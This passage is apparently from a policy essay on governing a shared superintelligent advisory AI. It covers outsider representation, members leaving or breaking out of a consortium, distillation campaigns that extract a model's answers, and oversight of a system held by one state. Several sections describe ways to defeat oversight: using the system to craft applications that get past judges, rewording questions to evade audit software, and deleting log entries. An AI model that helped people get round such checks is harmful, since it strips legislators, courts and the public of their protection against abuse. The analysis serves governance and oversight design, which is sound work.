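Board seats do seem to affect who gets money. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found in 2010 that developing countries with a director on the World Bank's board received more than twice as much from its main lending arm as other countries, a difference of about $60 million. They found no such effect at the bank's arm for the poorest countries. The finding weakens the case for group seats, because the money went to the country that held the seat. If Kenya represented 25 African states on a consortium's board, the seat might help Kenya's questions without helping those of the other 24. Rotating the seat every year or two would spread the advantage.

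Donors that give up votes can also regain influence through funding. In a 2020 study of climate finance, Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru found that rich states that gave up control over votes sought it through funding rules instead, by earmarking their contributions. Graham's later book traces a similar change across the UN, where each state usually has one vote but donors increasingly pay for the projects they choose. At the World Health Organization, compulsory dues supplied most of the money in the 1970s but less than a fifth by 2020. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their dues until these cover half of its core budget. Donors also earmark for other reasons, such as showing voters what their taxes bought, so lost votes explain only part of the growth in earmarking.

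Earmarked computing time would weaken outsiders' votes in the same way. If the founders reserved 800 of 1,000 questions for their own projects, outsiders with half the votes would have a say only on the other 200. A limit on earmarking would do more for outsiders than a few extra seats. Even with a limit, the largest contributor could still stop paying. The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026, and the recipients, with twelve seats, could not prevent it.

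### Governments that don't speak for their people

Giving an unelected government a say could leave its people worse off than giving it none. The government might propose questions about how to find dissidents, or sell its power to block. About two-fifths of the world's people live in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes as "not free".

This objection is a strong argument against giving outside states the power to block, but a weak one against giving them any other say. An unelected government can still report truthfully that its coast is flooding, and its people can use a published answer about flood defences no matter who asked for it. The founders' governments don't speak for Bangladeshis either, even if their own citizens elected them fairly. Outsiders' questions should go through the same checks as members' questions, which would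 stop the question about dissidents.

Non-governmental groups offer another route. More than 1,000 organisations took part in the Geneva Dialogue. Afterwards, the Global Network Initiative brought together campaigners, academics and companies, many of them from poorer countries, to discuss how to take part in future (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). But Natorski finds that states still set the agenda and make the final decisions, however many other participants they invite. The groups that can afford to send people to Geneva are also unrepresentative of the world's population.

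A citizens' assembly instead chooses its members by lot. These ordinary people hear from experts, deliberate over several weeks or months and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed an assembly for AI in September 2026. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion ban, and voters approved its recommended change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them.

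The one attempt at a worldwide version was the Global Assembly on climate in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 places on a map at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one for a final draw. A lottery like this gives people equal chances, which favours populous states. A country of 10 million people would have about a 12% chance of getting at least one of the 100 members, while India and China would have about 17 each. The members also have no voters to answer to, and few could judge a technical question without relying on whoever briefed them. If the consortium's strongest member supplied those experts, it could influence the result without any vote. An assembly would be best at questions of value, such as whether the consortium should put cures for rare diseases ahead of cheaper food.

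### A minimum package

The charter could give outside states a modest say without giving them control. This section assumes 150 outside states, and 1,000 questions a year on a budget of $1 billion, as in the earlier examples. Non-members would also receive money and equity.

| Part | What outsiders would get | Cost to the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reply | 30 days to comment on new rules and on plans with effects abroad, with written reasons if the board disagrees | A month's delay, except in emergencies, and a small staff |
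| Observers | Six rotating regional seats without votes, at meetings outside the strongest member's territory or online | Less privacy and some risk of leaks |
| Questions | 50 questions a year, with published answers | 5% of capacity, or about $50 million |
| Limit on earmarking | At least 80% of computing time under the board's ordinary rules | Less freedom to reserve time for their own projects |
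| Power to delay | Four of the six observers can hold up a dangerous answer for 60 days while a tribunal reviews it | Up to two months on a few answers |

Fifty questions would give each outside state one every three years on average, so neighbouring states would do better to pool theirs. Bangladesh, India and Nepal might ask together about floods on the rivers they share. The founders would lose little, since published answers would help them too.

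The observers could not outvote the United States under MacAskill's draft, but they would make a quiet takeover harder. If a member started skipping the queue or replacing staff, the six observers would also see it and report it to 150 governments. They would be less useful if the board settled matters privately before its meetings, as the IMF's board often does, so they should also be able to see the record of exceptions and refused questions.

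The founders would object most to the power to delay, with some reason, because a rival could pay observers to obstruct them. As with the kill switches, a threshold reduces this risk. If the rival had an independent 20% chance of winning over each observer, it would get the four it needed less than 2% of the time, compared with 74% if one were enough. The threshold would help less if neighbours acted together. The delay would also have to be limited to answers with severe effects outside the consortium, such as the plan for spraying the atmosphere, and the same observers should not be able to renew it. A founder that couldn't wait 60 days could still ask its own private system, if it had one, and Bangladesh might then not learn about the spraying until it affected the weather there.

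## Preparing for a member that leaves

A former member of a consortium would know far more about the system than a state that never joined. A member can withdraw lawfully by giving notice and waiting for the period set in the charter. The other members can also expel it by voting it out or letting its agreement lapse. In a breakout, a member builds its own system or copies the shared one, usually in secret, and may keep its seat while it does this.

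In all three cases, the others can recover very little.

| What a leaver may keep | Could the others take it back? | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it has read | No | Withholding dangerous answers before any member reads them |
| Trained staff | No, unless they are other members' citizens | Rotating staff, so that no state's nationals learn the whole process |
| Methods for training and running the system | No, though methods go out of date | Dividing the work among separate teams |
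| Hardware on its territory | Only with its consent or by force | Chips that need the other members' permission to run |
| Copied weights | No, and the others may not know about the copy | Guarding the weights from the first day of training |

### The Quebec Agreement and Britain's bomb

In the summer of 1941, Britain was ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt offered Churchill a joint project that October, but Churchill took until December to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". American officials soon decided that they could manage without British help and stopped sharing information about plutonium and bomb design. In response, Britain stopped sending scientists.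 But British officials estimated that a project of their own would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel in wartime, so they tried to persuade the Americans to cooperate again.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943 that had no end date and no rules for leaving. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would divide scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists working on the same problems would share information fully, but sharing information about large plants would require case-by-case arrangements. The American president would set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after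 the war. According to UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), the agreement took effect the day it was signed, and the government's published version dates from 1954.

British physicists then did important work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and several led groups there. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to collaborate after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, quotes their promise that the collaboration would last "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement, which someone had misfiled among naval papers. The general who ran the American project doubted that the British copy was genuine.

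In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with plants to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more. According to Arneson, American officials also worried that a plutonium plant in Britain would be exposed to attack in a future war. Another good reason for caution was that a British physicist from the joint project's Canadian laboratory had just confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

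Congress ended the technical cooperation by passing the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946) forbade exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The penalties for disclosing secret data included death. A treaty could override the act only if the Senate or Congress approved the treaty afterward. Congress had not known about the earlier wartime promises, let alone approved them. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

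Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and British staff from the wartime laboratory in Montreal designed a research reactor. The knowledge they brought back had gaps, notably in working with plutonium metal. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, nearly six years after the decision, and so reached the stage the United States had reached in 1945. A month later, the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

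Uranium gave Britain more leverage than the signed promises had. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so Britain built up a stock while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947. Under the arrangement reached in January 1948, it got most of the ore and Britain got limited exchanges of information in nine areas. Britain also lost its formal say over the use of the bomb. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs.

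The United States cut Britain off from the joint project by passing a domestic law, without withdrawing or expelling Britain. Exit rules that take effect only after a formal notice would not have applied. A charter could cover such cases by treating any national law or order that cuts off other members for more than 30 days as a notice of withdrawal.

### North Korea, Urenco and Eurodif

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North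 Korea kept its reactor, the spent fuel and the people who knew how to extract plutonium from it, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions in Resolution 1718, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these did not stop the programme. A consortium should at least require a member that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

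Pakistan obtained enrichment technology from a consortium it had never joined. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had created Urenco to enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium used in bombs from the rest. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in 1972 and helped translate German centrifuge designs. He went home in 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An AI consortium would therefore have to watch its contractors' employees as closely as its members.

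Iran had earlier tried to get enriched uranium by paying for it. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the French-led Eurodif enrichment plant and took an indirect 10% stake, with a right to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the order and stopped its payments. It later asked for its share of the uranium, but France refused. In 1991 the two governments settled, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its stake but never got the uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich at home, which Iran did with centrifuges based on the designs Khan had taken. Iran had other motives too, but the case shows how a member that is refused its share may turn to a breakout.

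### CERN's break with Russia and the American withdrawals

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a full member, and its scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's member states decided in December 2023 to let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 people from Russian institutes lost their access, though some had moved to institutes elsewhere and could stay. The long warning gave the experiments time to replace Russian staff and equipment. CERN also had to cover about 40 million Swiss francs that Russia had been expected to contribute to an upgrade.

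The physicists who left kept their skills and could still read CERN's published results, but this did CERN little harm. CERN also kept a separate agreement with an international institute near Moscow whose largest contributor is Russia. An expelled member of an AI consortium would look for a similar way back in, perhaps through an ally or a jointly owned university.

The United States has shown how easily the strongest member can leave. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress had promised a year's notice and payment of that year's dues. The country waited the year but left owing about $260 million. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from another 66 international bodies and treaties. The United States is due to leave UNESCO,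 the UN's cultural agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

These organisations can carry on with less money. An AI consortium that lost the United States might also lose half its data centres, most of its engineers and the company that runs the system.

### How long a breakout would take

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. A simple estimate divides the work by the speed:

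T = W / R

The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, T, longer than other countries would need to notice a breakout and respond. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of work. The agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 older centrifuges, each of which could do about one unit a year, so T was about a year, up from two or three months before the agreement. A state that already has partly enriched uranium has less work left. By 2024, Iran had a large stock of it and better centrifuges, and T was down to a week or two.

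For an AI consortium, W could be the number of operations needed to train a system as good as the shared one, and R the combined speed of the leaver's chips. Suppose the shared system took 10^28 operations, ten times the limit for unapproved training in MacAskill's draft for Forethought. A leaver with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. Retained knowledge would reduce the remaining work, as partly enriched uranium does for a country building a bomb. If the consortium's methods let the leaver train an equally good system with a tenth of the operations, it would need less than four months. If it had copied the weights, it would need only enough chips to run them, and could start within days.

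Evidence from the AI industry suggests that followers with enough chips and engineers catch up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago the best public closed model first matched the best model whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

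If a consortium had a three-month lead and required twelve months' notice, a departing member could match the level the consortium had when notice was given about nine months before formally leaving. The consortium would have advanced further by then, as the United States had by 1952. But a member that wanted one ability, such as breaking a rival's ciphers, might not need to match the newest system. Even a small state with no laboratory could download a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro as a starting point.

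Unreleased models could make the real gap wider than the public one. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader kept each model private for four months before release, a three-month public gap would mean a seven-month gap in ability. For the gap to match the notice period, the leader would have to keep each model private for nine months. A consortium might never release its strongest system, so outsiders could neither copy it nor learn from its answers. However, followers have private models too. According to 佘 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It released the weights 11 days later, so the lag was 53 days at launch and 64 when the weights came out.

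### Training a rival on the answers

While still in the consortium, a member could also shorten its breakout time by training its own model on the answers. In this process, called distillation, engineers send many questions to the stronger model, save the answers, and adjust the weaker model's weights until it gives similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts.

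In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. These are the accusers' own counts, and they don't show how much the rival models improved as a result.

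佘 reports that Moonshot attributed the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 mainly to its own design work. 佘 also notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, and treats this as evidence against the view that Chinese models depend on distillation. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because Moonshot could have used answers from before then. Even critics of distillation tend to see it as a way to catch up with the leader rather than overtake it, but catching up would be enough for most members that leave.

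The consortium in the earlier examples answers only 1,000 deep questions a year, but even that many could help train a rival. A few good examples can greatly improve a weaker model that already has most of the knowledge. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Members might also send a million easier questions a year. If the largest member, A, sent 47% of them, the same share as for the deep questions, it would collect 470,000 answers, about three times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

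The consortium would do better to show the full reasoning behind its answers only to checkers at a guarded site than to withhold it from everyone, which would make it harder for members to check whether an answer was right. It would also do well to look for large batches of questions that seem designed to cover a whole subject.

### Which exit clauses would bind the strongest member

A notice period gives the remaining members time to change keys, replace staff and find money. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year, according to Scher and colleagues. But A could use a year's notice to collect another 471 deep answers.

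The charter could stop a leaver's questions about AI, chips and military subjects as soon as it gave notice, and let its medical and scientific questions continue until the year ended. If notice ended all access immediately, A would ask its most valuable questions before giving notice, and honest withdrawal would become less attractive than a secret breakout. Monthly quotas would prevent a rush before notice, since A could ask no more than about 39 deep questions a month.

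Requiring a departing member to return material works best when inspectors can count the material. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing member, during its year of notice, to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. They say this goes further than any withdrawal clause they could readily find. It would be more useful than a promise to delete answers, because even copied weights need chips to run on. A small member might comply, but the United States would be very unlikely to give up its data centres to satisfy a treaty it was leaving.

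Scher and colleagues also describe licence locks for all new AI chips, which would work much like the founders' kill switches and let the other members disable a departing member's chips without its consent. To be effective against the United States, the locks would have to cover nearly all the advanced chips there, because American companies would own far more of them than the consortium did. The United States would probably refuse this unless it could lock everyone else's chips in a similar way.

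The prospect of losing equity would deter small members most. If the project in MacAskill's draft earned $1 trillion a year, each founder other than the United States would lose about $19 billion a year on average by leaving. The United States would lose $520 billion a year, but it might expect to earn more from a system it controlled alone. Forfeiture also gives the remaining members a reason to push someone out, so the forfeited money should go to states outside the consortium.

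Some duties, such as keeping secrets and accepting inspection, could continue after a member left. Russia gave notice to the Council of Europe, a human rights body, in March 2022, and the council expelled it the next day. The European Convention on Human Rights bound Russia for another six months, but in June Russia passed a law against carrying out judgments under it that had become final after 15 March. The draft by Scher and colleagues would enforce its continuing duties by letting the other members sabotage a former member's project to build a superintelligence or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. That threat might stop a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war.

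MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Omitting one would not keep the United States from leaving, since the World Health Organization's constitution has no such clause either and the United States still gave notice to withdraw. It would only leave the members without agreed terms for the departure. The charter should at least suspend a departing member's votes from the day it gives notice. Otherwise, the United States could use its 52% of the votes during its last year to set those terms itself.

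Clauses are most likely to bind the strongest member if the others can carry them out without its cooperation. If it left, they could recall their engineers, refuse to buy its AI products, and keep running the data centres on their own territory. They could also stop selling it the machines that make advanced chips, which come mainly from the Netherlands and depend on German and Japanese suppliers. The uranium dispute suggests that a shortage can bring even the strongest partner back to negotiate. The members should commit to these steps in the charter, because after a departure each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

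Supply cuts work slowly, however. A member that left with two years' worth of spare chips could finish a four-month breakout long before it ran short. The consortium would therefore need to track how many chips its strongest member was buying, and ask why if the number rose well above what that member's known projects could use.

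## Overseeing a system held by one state

If the strongest member left with a working copy, or if the states never agreed on a charter, one government would hold the advisory AI alone. A national project could move faster than a consortium and would need to share fewer secrets, but only that state's own legislators and judges would have legal power over it. Their record of overseeing secret programmes, notably nuclear weapons and wiretapping, is mixed.

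| Body | When it acts | What it can do | How often it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977 | Before and during a programme | Write the laws and approve spending | No count exists |
| US intelligence committees, since 1976 | Mostly after the president has decided | Hold hearings and cut budgets | They cannot refuse an operation |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, since 1978 | Before surveillance starts | Refuse or change an order | 11 of about 33,900 applications up to 2012 |
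| British judicial commissioners, since 2017 | After a minister signs, before the warrant starts | Refuse the warrant | Well under 1% in most years |
| Dutch review board (TIB), since 2018 | After a minister signs, before the operation starts | Refuse the operation | About 5% in its first year |

### Committees that the executive must inform

Few legislators have had as much power over a secret programme as the members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The 1946 act that created the committee also cut Britain off from American nuclear research. The agency that ran the bomb programme had to keep the committee's nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went through them, and they gradually gained control over the agency's spending too.

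Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mostly pushed for more nuclear development. Brien McMahon, the chairman, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed it, and later members championed nuclear submarines and power stations. By the 1970s critics saw the committee as a promoter of the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee in charge of an advisory AI could easily become a promoter too, because its members would share the credit for new medicines and weapons.

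The committee was also a security risk. Its staff wrote a secret history of the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost an extract on an overnight train, and nobody ever found it. An executive that wanted to keep legislators away from its question log could cite such cases with some justification.

After newspaper reports of illegal spying, a Senate committee under Frank Church spent 1975 and early 1976 examining the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of international telegrams for decades. The investigation led to the present intelligence committees, which the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977. The president has to tell these committees about covert operations but doesn't need their consent.

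Legislators who are told about a secret programme can do less to oversee it if they can't get advice or speak about it in public. In 2003 the White House briefed a few senior legislators on a warrantless wiretapping programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules forbade. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so publicly because the true answer was classified. It came out only when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that June.

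### Judges who approve in advance

The chief justice picks the eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from the ordinary federal courts. The judges usually hear only the government's side, in secret. From 1979 to 2012 they refused about one application in 3,000.

A refusal rate this low could come from a strict court as well as from a rubber stamp. Suppose officials consider 1,000 wiretaps, of which 100 would be unlawful. If the court is strict, their lawyers expect refusals and drop 99 of the unlawful ones, and the judges refuse the last. If the court is lax, the lawyers submit all 1,000, and the judges catch one unlawful wiretap by luck and approve the other 99.

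| | Applications | Refused | Approval rate | Unlawful wiretaps approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict court, careful lawyers | 901 | 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| Lax court, careless lawyers | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 99 |

Counting changes as well as refusals gives a better picture of the court's scrutiny. Its presiding judge reported that during three months of 2013, about 24% of applications changed substantially after the judges raised questions. In 2017 the court refused 26 of 1,614 applications outright, refused 50 in part, modified 391, and left about 71% unchanged.

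The most direct test is to check the applications against the evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 serious errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four different judges had approved those applications. The inspector general then looked at 29 other applications and reported missing files for four and apparent errors in the other 25. The department later told the court that only two of these errors were material and that neither invalidated the surveillance. Most of the applications the judges approved were probably sound, but the judges had no way of knowing which ones weren't. A court for an advisory AI could also have independent lawyers submit a few deliberately flawed applications each year to test whether the judges notice.

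In Britain, a minister signs a warrant for interception and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect before approval, and the commissioner has three working days to decide. This "double lock" depends on what the agency discloses. MI5, the domestic security service, stored intercepted data in ways that broke the legal safeguards and didn't tell the commissioners until 2019. In 2023 a tribunal found serious failings going back to 2014. Ministers and judges had been approving warrants based on false assurances.

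The Dutch board, the TIB, has three members. At least two must be experienced judges, and the third can be a technical expert. The first technical expert was Ronald Prins, who had founded a computer-security company. Having a member who understood hacking probably helped the board refuse requests more often than its British counterpart, though the two countries count requests differently. The intelligence services complained that the board's reviews were too slow for operations against Russian and Chinese hackers. Bert Hubert, who succeeded Prins, resigned in 2022 in protest at a plan to replace some of these advance reviews with supervision during operations. Parliament responded to the services' complaints by passing the plan into law, which has been in force since July 2024.

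An advisory AI would prompt the same complaint sooner. A government might ask hundreds of questions a day, and three people couldn't approve each one beforehand. They could approve the few on subjects where an abuse would be hard to undo, such as elections, named citizens, journalists and the courts. The rest would need checks afterwards.

### Section 702 and the ruling nobody may read

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. It covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The surveillance court approves the general rules once a year but does not review individual targets. Messages that Americans send to those targets go into the same database, and the FBI can search part of it.

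In 2023 the government published a court opinion describing more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules. Agents had looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and people arrested in the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder. Justice Department lawyers had found the abuses by reading the FBI's records of its searches. The FBI tightened its procedures, and its reported searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024.

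That drop may be partly an illusion, because searches that leave no record don't appear in any count. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that in March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The judges still approved the programme for another year.

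The public can't read the judges' reasons. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in late September that the government's 180-day deadline to declassify the ruling had passed without a release. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems". An oversight law for an advisory AI should let the judges publish their rulings after giving the executive a few weeks to propose deletions.

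Section 702 expired in June 2026, after Democratic support for renewal collapsed when the president put a loyalist, Bill Pulte, in temporary charge of the intelligence agencies. Collection has continued because existing court orders run until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Wyden wants a warrant rule before any renewal. Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new, Democratic-controlled Congress meets in January, and one Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

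An expiry date is one of the strongest tools a legislature has, because it forces the executive to seek renewal. Here the court orders gave the executive nine extra months. Legislators are also reluctant to end a programme that the government relies on, and officials say that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings. Reliance on a superintelligent adviser would be greater. Its expiry date would have to shut down the system itself, even if earlier approvals were still in force. The first expiry date should come early, before every ministry has built its work around the system's answers.

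### When the executive turns on its overseers

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's use of torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents on computers in a CIA-controlled building. The staff found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms, and the CIA then searched their part of the system to find out how they had got it. When Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said so in March 2014, CIA director John Brennan dismissed the idea. In July the CIA's inspector general confirmed that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. Brennan apologised, but a review board recommended no punishment.

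The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency that examines counter-terrorism programmes, had less protection, and its opponent was easier to identify. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so the board had only one member left, too few to start new investigations or issue reports in its own name. A judge ruled that May that two of the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within weeks. The board had published influential reports on Section 702 but could not produce another while Congress argued over renewing it.

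Both bodies depended on the executive for something essential, one for its computers and the other for its members' jobs. An overseer of an advisory AI would need its own premises and equipment, and members whom the president couldn't dismiss. Congress can provide the equipment. Whether it can protect the members depends on the courts' view of presidential power, so it would be safer to place the overseers inside Congress, where the president has never had the power to dismiss anyone.

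### Checking a sample of the questions

Suppose a government asks 100,000 questions a year and ten of them are abusive, perhaps requests for ways to discredit an opposition leader. Auditors pick questions at random and read them. If they check a share *s* of the log and recognise every abuse they read, the chance that they miss all ten is about

(1 − s)^10

| Share checked | Questions read | Chance of missing all ten | Auditors needed at half an hour each |
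|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 90% | Less than one |
| 5% | 5,000 | 60% | About 1.5 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 11% | About 6 |
| 26% | 26,000 | 5% | About 8 |

Eight auditors would cost very little compared with a machine that costs billions, so lack of money, the usual excuse for checking only a small sample, doesn't apply. But the table overstates how much the auditors would catch. If they recognised an abusive question only half the time, checking 20% of questions would miss all ten abusive ones about 35% of the time. If an official asked just one such question, there would be a 20% chance that an auditor read it.

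The auditors could do better by reading the riskiest questions first. Suppose software picks out 2,000 questions that mention elections, courts, journalists or named citizens, and these include eight of the ten abuses. By reading all 2,000, the auditors would find all eight with a tenth of the work of the 20% check. If officials learned what the software looked for, they could reword their questions to avoid it, so the auditors should also read a random sample.

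These checks work only if the log is complete. An official who can delete ten questions can hide them even from auditors who read the whole log, just as the FBI's filtered searches were left out of the count. Comparing the log with the computing time used, as a consortium might do, would reveal large gaps but probably not ten missing short questions. The machine should therefore send each question to the overseers' own storage before it starts answering.

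The timing of oversight matters more for a question-answerer than for wiretaps. A judge can stop an unlawful wiretap halfway and order the agency to destroy the recordings, but an official who has read a good plan for winning an election unfairly already has the full benefit of the answer. Checking a sample of questions afterward deters people who fear punishment, but it would do little to deter a government that expected the plan to keep it in office.

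### Asking the system how to manage its overseers

An executive that controls a superintelligent question-answerer could ask it how to deal with a difficult oversight committee. An aide could ask which two members were most likely to drop an inquiry and what each would want in return, or how to brief legislators in so much detail that they overlooked the one page that mattered. Officials have always tried to do these things, but until now both they and their overseers have had only ordinary human skill.

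The system would weaken approval in advance more than any other form of oversight. Suppose a particular judge would approve a doubtful application 40% of the time, depending on how the lawyers wrote it. The system writes ten versions different enough to count as independent attempts and predicts the judge's reaction to each, and the government submits the best one. The chance that the judge would approve at least one version is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%, and if the predictions are accurate, the government can pick a version that would succeed. The court's approval rate would then be close to 100%, even though the judge was neither deferential nor careless and the lawyers weren't careful in any useful sense.

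A legislature could forbid questions about its members, their staff and the judges, and have auditors check for such questions first. That would stop the crude questions, but not one about how cautious lawyers in general respond to technical evidence, which is a normal thing for a government to ask.

A better remedy is to let the people who check the government use the system too. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. If such a lawyer could ask the advisory AI for the strongest objections to an application, the judge would hear two well-prepared arguments instead of one. The auditors could ask it to find groups of harmless-looking questions that together made up a forbidden project, which eight people reading at random would almost certainly miss. Congress has sometimes been careless about its own expertise,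 as in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, to save about $20 million a year.

If the overseers used a terminal that the executive controlled, they would repeat the Senate committee's mistake. The executive could read their questions and learn what they suspected, or alter the answers they received. The overseers would need their own chips and their own copy of the weights, with a way to confirm that it was the same model the executive used. The executive would surely object that a second copy gives thieves a second target. That is a serious risk, and I don't see how to avoid it while keeping the overseers independent, but it is probably smaller than the risk of letting the executive control their access.

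The overseers could also abuse their access. A committee chairman might ask the system how to defeat a rival in a primary election. The court could audit the committee's questions while the committee audited the executive's, and questions could require the consent of a member from each main party. But if one party held both the presidency and the legislature, its members might agree not to look for abuses. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry that the majority doesn't want. A law could similarly give the minority party a fixed number of audit questions that nobody else could block.

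### The accord of September 2026 and the bills before Congress

American policy in late 2026 deals almost entirely with companies. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six of them, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

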